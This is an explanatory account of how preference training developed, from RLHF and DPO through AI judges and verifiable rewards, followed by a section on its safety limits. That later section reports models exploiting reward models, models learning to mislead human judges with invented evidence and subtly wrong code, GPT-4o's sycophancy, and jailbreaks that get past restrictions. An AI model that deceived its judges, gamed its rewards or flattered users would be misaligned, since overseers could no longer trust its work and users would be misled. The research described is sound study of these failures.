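In the example, this is 0.5 × ln(0.88 / 0.5) − 0.5 × ln(0.12 / 0.5), or 0.28 + 0.72, which gives back the original gap of 1.

The last step is to put this gap into the loss that developers already used for reward models. If the judge preferred A, the loss is

loss = −ln[1 / (1 + e^(−d))]

Training now adjusts the language model itself to predict the judges' choices. Suppose β is 0.1. At the start, p equals p₀ for both answers, so d is 0, the predicted chance that a judge prefers A is 50%, and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that later in training, A is 20 times as likely as it was at the start and B is one-twentieth as likely. The logarithms of p/p₀ are then about 3 and −3, so d is 0.1 × 6 = 0.6. The predicted chance rises to 65% and the loss falls to 0.44.

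DPO needs only two networks, the model in training and a fixed copy of the starting model, while PPO needs four. The model doesn't need to generate answers during training, which removes the slowest part of the process. A team that can do supervised fine-tuning can run DPO with much the same software.

The method has weaknesses that follow from the same mathematics. Because only the gap matters, training can reduce the loss by making both answers less likely. If A falls to a tenth of its starting probability and B to one four-thousandth, d is again about 0.6. Similarly, when Huang and colleagues applied DPO to summaries, the implied scores of preferred and rejected answers generally fell together. These scores also predicted judges' choices less accurately than an ordinary reward model did, for all three model sizes. Another weakness is that DPO learns only from answers already collected.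 In PPO, the reward model scores new answers as the model changes, so it can respond to habits that appear during training.

### Zephyr

Lambert writes that for the first several months no clearly influential model used DPO, and that progress depended on finding a lower learning rate, the setting that controls how much each training step changes the model. The simple recipe was therefore also missing a detail, though it was one setting rather than a list of 25.

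The breakthrough was Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model that a Hugging Face team, including Lambert, released in October 2023. The team fine-tuned a base model from the French company Mistral on about 200,000 conversations generated by ChatGPT. For DPO, it used UltraFeedback, a public dataset of 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from various models, scored by GPT-4. For each prompt, the team used the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and a random choice from the other three as the rejected one.

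Training runs typically took two to four hours on 16 A100s, which would cost $64 to $128 at the $2 per processor-hour assumed earlier for Llama 2. This excludes the cost of GPT-4's judgments, which UltraFeedback had already collected. Meta's comparisons for Llama 2 may have cost $25 million.

On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10, Zephyr scored 7.34 and Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat scored 6.86. On AlpacaEval, another test with GPT-4 as judge, Llama 2-Chat was slightly ahead, by 92.7% to 90.6%. Zephyr was weaker at mathematics and programming. Its scores probably overstate its quality, because GPT-4 judged both the training data and the tests, so a model that had learned to produce answers GPT-4 rates highly would have an advantage. Zephyr also started from Mistral's base model, which was newer than Meta's. Even so, a small team had used preference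 training to produce a popular chat model without hiring people to judge responses.

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, applied DPO to a 70-billion-parameter model, Tülu 2, in November. Lambert worked on that model too, and says that Christopher Manning, one of DPO's inventors, thanked him for "saving DPO". Lambert has a stake in these releases being seen as important, but Huang and colleagues also cite Zephyr and Tülu 2 as evidence that DPO works on larger models. According to Lambert, any good model since late 2023 has needed some form of preference training.

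### Whether DPO is as good as PPO

Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO did slightly better than PPO. On the Reddit summaries, GPT-4 rated DPO's output above human-written summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. Their largest models had only about 6 billion parameters. The comparison also depended on how well they had tuned PPO, and the replication studies show that PPO is hard to tune.

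Shusheng Xu and colleagues, however, found in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) that carefully tuned PPO beat DPO on all their tasks, including difficult programming problems. They argued that DPO can come to favour answers unlike any in its training data, because nothing in the data penalises them. Hamish Ivison and colleagues at the Allen Institute, in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), also found PPO ahead, but by at most 2.5 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in general tasks. Better preference data made a larger difference, up to 8 points on some measures.

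Hu and colleagues ran a small comparison on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, using GPT-4 to judge answers to 160 prompts. PPO beat the supervised model 63.5% of the time, and DPO beat it 60.1% of the time. Each figure had a standard error of 3.8 points, so the difference between PPO and DPO could easily be chance. PPO's answers were also 12% longer, and language models used as judges tend to favour longer answers.

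The studies disagree partly because they tested different things. The two methods perform similarly on short summaries and everyday conversation, where existing comparisons cover most of what a model is likely to write. PPO's advantage is clearer in programming and mathematics, where it helps to try new answers and have them scored. That advantage also depends on the skill of the people running PPO. A laboratory with PPO experts might gain a couple of points from it, while a small team might lose more than that through one undetected error.

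### Complexity and trialability

Publication spread knowledge of RLHF quickly, but few small teams regularly used the full method. Rogers's idea of complexity explains much of this. DeepSpeed-Chat and similar packages made PPO easy to start, but failed runs were still hard to diagnose. The reward could rise while the answers got worse, and detecting this required human judges or a trusted substitute. DPO could also fail, but each attempt took only a few hours.

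Small trials of RLHF could be quick, but they were a poor guide to larger ones. Microsoft's script could take a 1.3-billion-parameter model through all three steps in 2.2 hours on one processor. An Iowa farmer who planted a few rows of hybrid corn learned roughly how the rest of his land would do, but a team that tested PPO on a small model could be misled. The small model might collapse, as some of Huang's 1-billion-parameter models did, when a larger one would have worked. Or it might succeed when a larger one would fail, because the fault in the Adam settings hardly showed in a small model and became serious in a larger one. With DPO, a team could run its trial on the 7-billion-parameter model that it meant to release.

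TRL's later history reflects the same preference for simpler methods. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) lists DPO among the library's stable features, a status methods reach when enough people use them to justify the work of maintaining them. PPO, the method the library originally served, is not among them, and the current documentation, Hugging Face's *TRL*, marks it as experimental. *TRL v1.0* also reports 3 million downloads a month, but that figure doesn't measure DPO use, because many people use TRL for supervised fine-tuning or newer kinds of reinforcement learning.

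Small teams had re-invented the practice, in Rogers's sense. They kept the comparisons, the Bradley–Terry formula and the drift penalty, all available in published work, but dropped the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Zephyr's developers also dropped the human judges. On the strict count, they did not adopt RLHF, but on the broad count they adopted preference training less than a year after ChatGPT's launch. They could do so at low cost because better-funded laboratories had already trained the models that generated and rated their data.

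## What replaced parts of RLHF after 2023

Small teams dropped parts of RLHF because they couldn't afford them, but large developers, who could afford the whole method, changed it too. By early 2025 these developers had substitutes for the human judges and for PPO, and in mathematics and programming they had begun to drop the learned reward. Some of this work had started before ChatGPT's success.

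### AI judges and written principles

Anthropic's researchers published *Constitutional AI* in December 2022, before most companies had hired any human judges. They wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people which answers were harmful, so they wrote 16 principles for an AI model to use in judging answers. Under one principle, the model had to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

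The method has two stages. In the first, a model trained with RLHF to be helpful answered requests designed to elicit something harmful, such as instructions for getting into a neighbour's wifi. The researchers then prompted the model to criticise each answer according to a randomly chosen principle and rewrite it. The first rewrite usually removed most of the harm, but they repeated the step four times. They fine-tuned a base model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

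The second stage produces preference data. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to a harmful request, and another model chooses between them in a multiple-choice question that includes one of the principles. The second model's probabilities for "A" and "B" are rescaled to add up to 100% and used as the label. If it assigns 0.06 to A and 0.02 to B, for example, the label is 75% for A. *Constitutional AI* reports that training on these percentages worked much better than simply marking A as the winner. When the second model reasoned in writing before choosing, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0% or 100%, and the researchers had to keep its labels between 40% and 60% to stop the assistant from learning extreme responses.

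The rest of the process was ordinary RLHF. Anthropic trained the reward model on 182,831 comparisons made this way and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, so people still supplied about 43% of the data.

Workers judged the new assistant more harmless than one trained on human judgments of harm, and it lost little helpfulness. It also hardly ever evaded a sensitive question. But the test favoured the new method, because Anthropic told workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The human judgments of harm came from an earlier period, when Anthropic's workers had tended to reward evasive answers. An assistant trained on human judgments collected under the new instruction might have done just as well. If training went on too long, the new assistant became harsh with users or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

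Principles are also faster to change than human labels. When a developer changes its mind about what it wants, it has to pay people for new comparisons, whereas with an AI judge it can edit a sentence and regenerate the labels. Anthropic's researchers also argued that anyone can read a short list of principles to see what a model is being taught, which nobody can work out by reading tens of thousands of comparisons. This is true, although a principle as vague as the one about a wise and friendly person leaves much of the decision to the judging model.

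In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google ran a fairer comparison of human and AI judges. They trained small PaLM 2 models on public preference data from OpenAI and Anthropic, once with the original human labels and once with labels from a larger PaLM 2 model. People then evaluated the results.

| Task | Measure | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Preferred to the supervised model | 73% | 71% |
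| Helpful conversation | Preferred to the supervised model | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless conversation | Answers rated harmless (supervised model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

The differences in the first two rows could be due to chance. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. The order of the two answers biased the AI judge, so they showed it every pair in both orders and averaged the results. Combining human and AI labels did no better than human labels alone. The judging model had not been trained with reinforcement learning, so its labels could not simply have reflected an earlier round of RLHF.

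Researchers also tried having an AI model score each answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, instead of using a reward model. People preferred the resulting summaries to the supervised model's 74% of the time.

Summaries and everyday conversation are fairly easy to judge, so these results may not hold for harder material. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as noisy with little bias, and AI feedback as biased with little noise. People's mistakes partly cancel out, but an AI judge with a mistaken standard applies it to every pair. The paper also mentions findings that AI feedback made models more harmless but sometimes less correct.

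The price difference was still hard to ignore for any company that had seen estimates of what Llama 2's comparisons cost. In a March 2026 lecture, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, Lambert notes that much of the feedback used in RLHF now comes from AI. In his book, he adds that developers use the same kind of AI judge to evaluate finished models and, more recently, to mark open-ended answers against written lists of criteria called rubrics.

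### Llama 3 and the return to simpler training

Meta had finished Llama 2's training with PPO. For Llama 3, a 2024 family of models with up to 405 billion parameters, it used no reinforcement learning against its reward model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training, each with the same steps:

1. People compared answers from two different models and sometimes edited the better one, which gave a ranking of three.
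2. Meta trained a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far.
3. A recent version of the chat model wrote 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, and the reward model selected the best.
4. Meta fine-tuned the base model on the selected answers and other data.
5. It then applied DPO, mainly using the newest comparisons.

DPO learns only from answers already collected, a weakness that fresh comparisons reduced. It also tends to make both answers in a pair less likely, so Meta added a term to the loss that kept the preferred answer probable. Meta also excluded formatting markers from the loss. These appear in both answers, so the loss was pushing their probability up and down at once, and the model sometimes repeated itself or stopped abruptly.

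Meta's researchers tried PPO again and found that DPO needed less computation on large models and performed better, especially at following precise instructions. Small teams had chosen DPO partly because PPO was hard to run, but difficulty alone can't explain Meta's switch, since Meta had already run PPO successfully on a 70-billion-parameter model. Meta still relied heavily on human judgment, because people made the comparisons used for both the reward model and DPO.

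### Comparing answers within a group

DeepSeek kept reinforcement learning but removed the value model, one of PPO's four networks. The value model estimates the expected reward, so that training can reinforce answers that do better than expected. It takes up a lot of memory. It is also hard to train, because the reward arrives only when the answer is finished, and in long reasoning the language model may later reverse what it wrote early on.

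*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a replacement, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same prompt several times, and training measures each answer against the rest of the group:

advantage = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

The standard deviation measures how spread out the rewards are. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model answers a mathematics problem four times and gets it right once, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or 1.73, and each wrong answer has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or −0.58. If three of the four answers were right, each of them would have an advantage of only 0.58, and the wrong one would have −1.73. Training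 therefore reacts most strongly to a rare success or a rare failure. If all four answers receive the same reward, the model learns nothing from the group.

The rewards can come from a reward model or from an automatic check. DeepSeek's first experiments generated 64 answers to each question and scored them with a reward model. That model was trained on whether answers were correct rather than on people's preferences, so this was not RLHF, though most of the method was the same.

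| Method | Networks |
|---|---|
| PPO with a reward model | Model in training, starting model, reward model, value model |
| GRPO with a reward model | Model in training, starting model, reward model |
| GRPO with an automatic check | Model in training, starting model |
| DPO | Model in training, starting model |

DeepSeek later compared GRPO with PPO on mathematics problems. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when one setting was left at the default used in most open-source versions, but nearly as well after the researchers changed it. GRPO's main advantage was therefore that it needed less memory and tuning. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of his book, Lambert gives similar reasons for the wider interest in algorithms without a value model.

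### Rewards from automatic checks

In mathematics and programming, software can compare an answer with the known solution or run the code, so developers did not need a reward model that a language model could learn to exploit. Meta was already using such checks to choose training examples. Training the largest Llama 3 model on its own programming answers did not help, and sometimes made it worse, until Meta's researchers ran the code and kept only the conversations that ended with working programs.

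The Allen Institute for AI used the checks as rewards. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They kept PPO and the usual objective, but put an automatic check where the reward model's score had been:

total reward = v − β · ln(p / p₀)

Here v is 10 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. About half of the 30,000 prompts were mathematics problems, and the rest were instructions that a program could check. This stage came after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The scores below are for the 405-billion-parameter version.

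| Test | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 93.6 | 94.2 | 95.5 |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| Conversation, judged by AI (AlpacaEval 2) | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |

DPO produced nearly all the improvement in conversation but lowered the score on harder mathematics. Verifiable rewards more than made up that loss. Lambert and colleagues tried adding a reward model's score to the automatic check and got worse results than from the check alone.

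The model could still over-optimize an exact reward. With a weaker drift penalty, average scores across all the tests usually fell, because the model could improve at the tasks the reward checked while getting worse at others.

Compute requirements also influenced which algorithm the team used at each stage. In one experiment on preference training, PPO took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took about four hours on one and scored slightly better. The team therefore used DPO for preferences and reserved PPO for verifiable rewards.

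### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek used verifiable rewards on a much larger scale to train R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025. It first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, from a base model with no supervised fine-tuning. R1-Zero received one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning between the required markers. Over 10,400 training steps, its score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

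Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) write in *DeepSeek-R1* that they avoided learned reward models for reasoning because they had seen language models exploit them during large-scale training. Retraining the reward models would also have taken a lot of computing and complicated the process.

R1-Zero reasoned well, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and it was weak at writing and general questions. For R1 itself, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable examples, then trained it with reinforcement learning based on automatic checks. It then fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 examples, roughly a quarter of them unrelated to reasoning, and ran a second round of reinforcement learning.

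DeepSeek added preference rewards in this last round. It trained one reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers. DeepSeek-V3, the company's existing chat model, judged each pair four times. DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear winner, and balanced the lengths of the winners and losers so that the reward model would not simply learn to favour long answers. A second reward model learned to recognise unsafe responses from 106,000 prompts with responses marked safe or unsafe. DeepSeek used both reward models only in the last 400 of the round's 1,700 steps, because Guo and colleagues found that longer training on preference rewards could lead the model to exploit them.

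The last round raised R1's scores on two tests of conversation, from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 75.6 to 92.3 on ArenaHard. Its AIME score rose only from 78.1 to 79.8. Since the model had already had plenty of training on reasoning, the preference rewards probably produced much of the gain in conversation. But the scores may exaggerate that gain. AI models grade both tests, and DeepSeek had labelled its helpfulness pairs with judging instructions in ArenaHard's format, so it had in effect trained R1 to satisfy a judge much like the one that would grade it.

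### Human preferences in late 2026

Lambert's December lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (2026) still lists preference training as one of three post-training methods. By then, reinforcement learning as a whole had grown so much that it took more computing than pretraining for some models, according to figures in the lecture.

| Model | Pretraining, in GPU-hours | Reinforcement learning, in GPU-hours | Ratio |
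|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | About 5% |
| Reflection's Beam, October 2026 | Under 4.1 million | About 7.1 million | More than 1.7 times |
| Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, November 2026 | About 0.11 million (estimate) | About 0.44 million | About 4 times (estimate) |

The pretraining figure for Inkling 2 Small is an estimate because Thinking Machines disclosed how long pretraining took but not how many processors it used. Lambert also cautions that GPU-hours overstate reinforcement learning's share of the actual computation, since processors spend much of that time generating answers.

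The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training and reinforcement learning grew from 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pretraining fell from 67% to 7%. The figures for later quarters are less certain.

These numbers don't measure the growth of RLHF, because they don't separate reinforcement learning by type of reward. According to Lambert, the largest runs use about a million practice environments to train agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Most of the rewards in those environments probably depend on whether the task succeeded. The computing used for training on human preferences could have stayed flat, or even grown, while becoming a much smaller share of the total.

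Lambert's *Training Overview* describes one of the newest recipes, which Xiaomi first documented in its January 2026 report on MiMo-V2-Flash. The developer trains several specialist models, each in its own field and with extensive reinforcement learning, and then trains a single final model to learn from all of them. DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra each used more than ten specialists, and Kimi K3 used nine. GLM-5 had three stages of reinforcement learning before the specialists' skills were merged. Recipes now vary so much that no single procedure is standard in the way that InstructGPT's three steps once were.

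In his March lecture, Lambert said that RLHF and human preferences "haven't gone away", but they were changing much more slowly and no longer had most of the industry's attention. The leading companies keep their full training methods private, so it is unclear how much human judgment they still buy.

### Re-invention or abandonment

The strict and broad counts give very different pictures of these models.

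| Model | Source of preferences | Use of preferences | RLHF in the strict sense | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitutional assistant, 2022 | People for helpfulness, AI for harm | Reward model and reinforcement learning | Partly | Yes |
| Llama 3, 2024 | Mostly people | Reward model to select answers, then DPO | No | Yes |
| Tülu 3, 2024 | Mostly AI | DPO | No | Yes |
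| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 2025 | None | None | No | No |
| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | AI for helpfulness | Reward models and reinforcement learning | No | Yes |

By the strict count, developers of several well-documented models had given up RLHF by early 2025. By the broad count, only R1-Zero had been trained without it, and DeepSeek went on to build a different model for the public. Most of the change was re-invention. Developers still compared pairs of answers, but changed who judged them and how the judgments were used. People also kept some role. At DeepSeek, for example, they rewrote some of the model's reasoning in a more natural style and checked examples that an AI had produced.

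For reasoning, developers did abandon the learned reward, partly out of disappointment. DeepSeek had seen its models exploit reward models, and the Tülu 3 team got worse results with a reward model than without one. But developers can do this only where a program can check whether an answer is good. Guo and colleagues say that creating reliable rewards for tasks such as writing is an unsolved problem, and for those tasks they relied on supervised examples and a short period of preference training. Verifiable rewards also have a different purpose from RLHF. They train a model to give correct answers, which is only part of what people want from an assistant. They therefore replaced some of RLHF and added a great deal that RLHF had never done.

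### How much verifiable rewards owed to RLHF

Tülu 3 borrows most clearly from RLHF. Its researchers took the RLHF objective and changed one term. They adapted their PPO settings from a replication of OpenAI's summarization project, and the replication's first author, Shengyi Huang, was a core member of the Tülu 3 team. They also found that the value model worked best when initialized from a reward model trained on preferences. People who had spent years getting RLHF to work were using the same skills and much of the same code.

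DeepSeek's method also descended from PPO as used in RLHF. Its training software could run PPO, GRPO or DPO, and had separate modules for reward models and automatic checks. A company with a system like this could change the source of the reward without rebuilding the rest. Some of the same people worked on both the algorithm and the automatic rewards. Junxiao Song, for example, proposed GRPO and introduced the automatic rewards for mathematics.

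The idea of rewarding correct answers had origins outside RLHF. Lambert and colleagues describe their method as a simplified form of earlier work in which language models learned from their own successful reasoning or from running code. They also credit others with using the method for mathematics alone. None of that work required human preferences, and R1-Zero shows that a strong base model can learn to reason without any preference training of its own. Large-scale training on automatic checks also needed things RLHF could not supply. For example, DeepSeek had to generate test cases for thousands of programming problems and verify that the tests rejected faulty solutions.

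The two methods thus had partly separate intellectual origins but shared much of their software and algorithms. Lambert writes of reinforcement learning on language models that "the original method that started us down this path was RLHF work". He helped to build both and may see more continuity than others would, but the Tülu 3 and DeepSeek systems support him on the software and algorithms. RLHF gave developers a reason to build reinforcement learning systems for language models several years before verifiable rewards became popular. Without it they could still have built those systems, but probably later. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from September 2024, would better show how much the staff mattered, because OpenAI had the most RLHF experience, but the company hasn't published its full training recipe.

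## Whether safety spread along with RLHF

The inventors of RLHF wanted to make AI safer, but most of the companies that adopted it wanted a better chatbot. Their products could still have become safer as a result. InstructGPT, for instance, made up information less often than GPT-3 and produced less toxic text when instructed to be respectful. But the inventors also hoped that, in the longer term, RLHF would be a starting point for supervising AI systems whose work people can't reliably judge, and a company could use RLHF for years without making any progress on that.

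### Christiano's case for the early work

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano defended the method mainly for its long-term benefits. He thought researchers had to build basic solutions before they could make much progress on harder problems. A warning that RLHF will fail in some way in the future persuades few people if nobody has built it or seen it fail, especially when existing models misbehave in simpler ways. A working system also lets researchers test their predictions, and Christiano thought the safety community was taking weak arguments about those predictions too seriously. More ambitious schemes such as debate need the same components as RLHF, above all a reward learned from expensive human judgments.

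He thought the harm had been small. In a footnote added later, he offered what he called a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI, from 2017 to 2020, had sped up AI progress in that period by a few tenths of a percent. Over three years, 0.3% is about three days, which fits his estimate that he had brought powerful AI forward by "a few days".

Christiano also said that the most compelling argument against the work's value was that safety researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches suited to smaller models. He had expected debate and similar methods to start giving interesting results on models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but he was wrong by a factor of about 100. Most follow-up research worked poorly on GPT-3 and succeeded only with later models. This is a serious concession, because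 an early basic solution is worth much less if the harder research can't start until years later.

### Three objections and his replies

Some critics objected that RLHF hastened dangerous capabilities by making AI more profitable. Christiano doubted that it mattered much to profits, and he thought delay also had drawbacks. If developers avoided RLHF, people would underestimate AI for longer and then invest more abruptly when they discovered their mistake. He compared avoiding RLHF to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public opposes new ones.

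Oliver Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by 8 to 16 weeks, while Christiano guessed 1 to 4. Habryka also gave RLHF much more of the credit for ChatGPT's success. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, so his figures imply that the method itself accounted for at least 4 to 8 weeks. He was also worried that ChatGPT had drawn Google and Microsoft into a race that would make AI harder to regulate, a harm that an estimate in weeks doesn't include. The two men's estimates differ mainly because they disagreed about what would have happened without RLHF.

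Another objection was that RLHF hides problems, because it trains a model not to do things that look bad, and a fault can remain after its symptoms have gone. Christiano answered that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or train one on the verdicts of a weak judge and have a stronger judge check the results. He thought RLHF would make it easier to produce realistic examples of such faults.

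The third objection was that RLHF gives developers false assurance, because they patch a problem and stop looking for a deeper solution. Christiano doubted that they would look for one anyway. He thought that if they ran into a problem RLHF could fix, they would use RLHF then, or some cruder patch. This is a reasonable prediction about busy companies, but it answers only half of the objection. A developer that tests its models by the same standard it used to train them can also be falsely reassured about a problem it hasn't noticed.

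Christiano wrote that improving RLHF isn't automatically alignment research, and that such work needs an argument that it addresses important failures.

### A negative alignment tax

*The case for a negative alignment tax*, an essay from around September 2024, argued that the alignment tax can be negative, meaning that making a model safer also makes it more capable. Its main example was RLHF, which it said had made the leading models' outputs less toxic and dangerous and the models better at tasks and conversation. According to the essay, all the leading companies had adopted RLHF, probably because they could not compete without it rather than out of heartfelt concern about catastrophe. The essay also cited Anthropic's finding that RLHF improved the company's largest models.

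If this is right, a safety technique that customers already demand can spread without anyone having to persuade companies to adopt it. The best imaginable case, according to the essay, is a method that removes the risk of catastrophe and improves performance so much that every serious competitor needs it.

One commenter objected that RLHF improves safety and usefulness together only when judges look for both. If a company told its judges to reward helpfulness and ignore harm, its model would probably become more capable, since users count refusals as a defect. Anthropic's 2022 experiments support this objection, because workers judging only helpfulness preferred assistants trained only to be helpful. The writers replied that refusals are a small part of what separates GPT-4 from its base model. That is true and shows that RLHF is useful, but it doesn't show that the usefulness comes from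 safety.

Another commenter argued that even if alignment research makes AI more useful on average, building a very powerful AI that is safe could still be much harder than building a dangerous one. The writers accepted this.

Another limit of RLHF is that judges can mark down only the faults they notice. Removing a fault they notice raises both safety and the model's score. Training does not penalize a fault they miss, and it can make one they mildly enjoy much more common.

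Suppose two answers are equally good except that one flatters the user, and judges choose the flattering one 55% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives the flattering answer a score 0.2 higher. If the starting model writes each answer half the time and β is 0.1, the model with the highest average total reward is e^(0.2/0.1), or 7.4, times as likely to write the flattering answer as the plain one, so it flatters the user 88% of the time. Real training usually stops well short of this optimum, and other qualities also affect the score, but a slight bias among the judges can still produce a much stronger bias in the model.

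### Limits that better practice can't remove

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) catalogued the method's faults. Models trained with it had revealed private information, invented facts, favoured particular political views and told users what they wanted to hear. Users could still get around the models' restrictions with cleverly written prompts.

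The catalogue separates problems that developers could solve within RLHF from fundamental ones, which would require a different method. The solvable problems include judges who are unrepresentative or careless, and malicious judges who try to plant bad behaviour. The fundamental problems include the difficulty of judging hard tasks. In one study that Casper and colleagues cite, people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors even with unlimited time.

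Casper and colleagues also count people's vulnerability to being misled as a fundamental problem. A reward model learns what people approve of, which can differ from what is good, and training exploits the difference. The line between fundamental and solvable problems is a matter of judgment, as they acknowledge. For example, they count as solvable a case in which people judged a robotic hand from flat images, and it learned to move between the camera and an object instead of reaching for it. Another camera might have solved that problem, but it wouldn't help people judge an argument they can't follow.

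Casper and colleagues wanted developers to treat RLHF as one safeguard among several and to disclose more about how they used it.

### Persuading people of wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the claim about misled judges directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used tasks with known answers so they could compare what people approved with what was correct. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, a similar-sized model wrote programs. They trained both models with PPO and did nothing to encourage deception.

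Thirty-five people judged the answers, and ten students with programming experience judged the code. Each judge had three minutes for an answer or ten for a program, and earned more for judging correctly. The last column of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Change in how often people approved | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers that judges accepted |
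|---|---|---|---|
| Questions; reward model trained on judgments of this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions; reward model trained on general chatbot comparisons | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs; reward for passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

The models barely became more accurate. When answering questions, they learned to invent or select evidence and to build consistent arguments for false conclusions. When writing programs, they learned to produce code that was harder to read and that passed the judges' tests despite being wrong. Wen and colleagues also tried a method that had detected deliberately planted flaws almost perfectly in other models, but it did no better than chance on these.

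Judging in the experiment was harder than in much real work. Few people can read 5,000 tokens in three minutes, and judges with more time would have caught more errors. The models were also small. But commercial labellers are normally hurried too, and users rarely check a chatbot's answer against the source.

In the programming experiment, the reward came from two simple tests chosen to resemble the ones people write, so this was not strictly RLHF. A developer that replaces human preferences with an automatic check can therefore get the same fault if that check is weak. The study is also a good example of what Christiano had predicted, because researchers used RLHF with weak judges and known answers to produce and study a realistic failure.

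### OpenAI withdraws an update

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them, became a public problem for OpenAI in April 2025. On 24 and 25 April the company released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model praised users too readily, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

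OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It gave a fuller explanation on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. Such ratings are often useful, since a thumbs down usually means something went wrong, but they can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment separating the effects of these changes.

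If the company was right, one learned reward had been limiting the flattery that another encouraged. The episode therefore shows that the choice of judge matters, not that training on human judgments always makes flattery worse. Paid labelers compare answers to questions that other people asked, while users rate answers about themselves, their plans and their arguments.

OpenAI's checks before release, like the new reward, gave too much weight to users' approval. The update did well on standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none reported sycophancy, and the company had no test for it that could block a release. OpenAI released the update because the users had responded positively. Users' approval had helped both to train the model and to justify its release, which is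 close to what critics had meant by false assurance.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) note in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that people have linked flattery by AI systems to reinforced delusions, a teenager's suicide and a murder-suicide, and that these cases led to lawsuits against OpenAI. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study by Cheng and colleagues found that AI systems endorse users' actions more often than people do, even when the actions are unsafe or unethical.

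### Where flattery comes from

Two studies from late 2026 complicate the common view that preference training makes models flatter users. Yang and colleagues tested three open models whose developers had used DPO or a closely related method and had published versions from each stage of training. One test measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, another how often it agreed with the user's opinions, and a third how far it protected the user's self-image when giving advice. Higher scores mean more flattery.

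| Test | Model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Agreeing with opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
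| Protecting self-image | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

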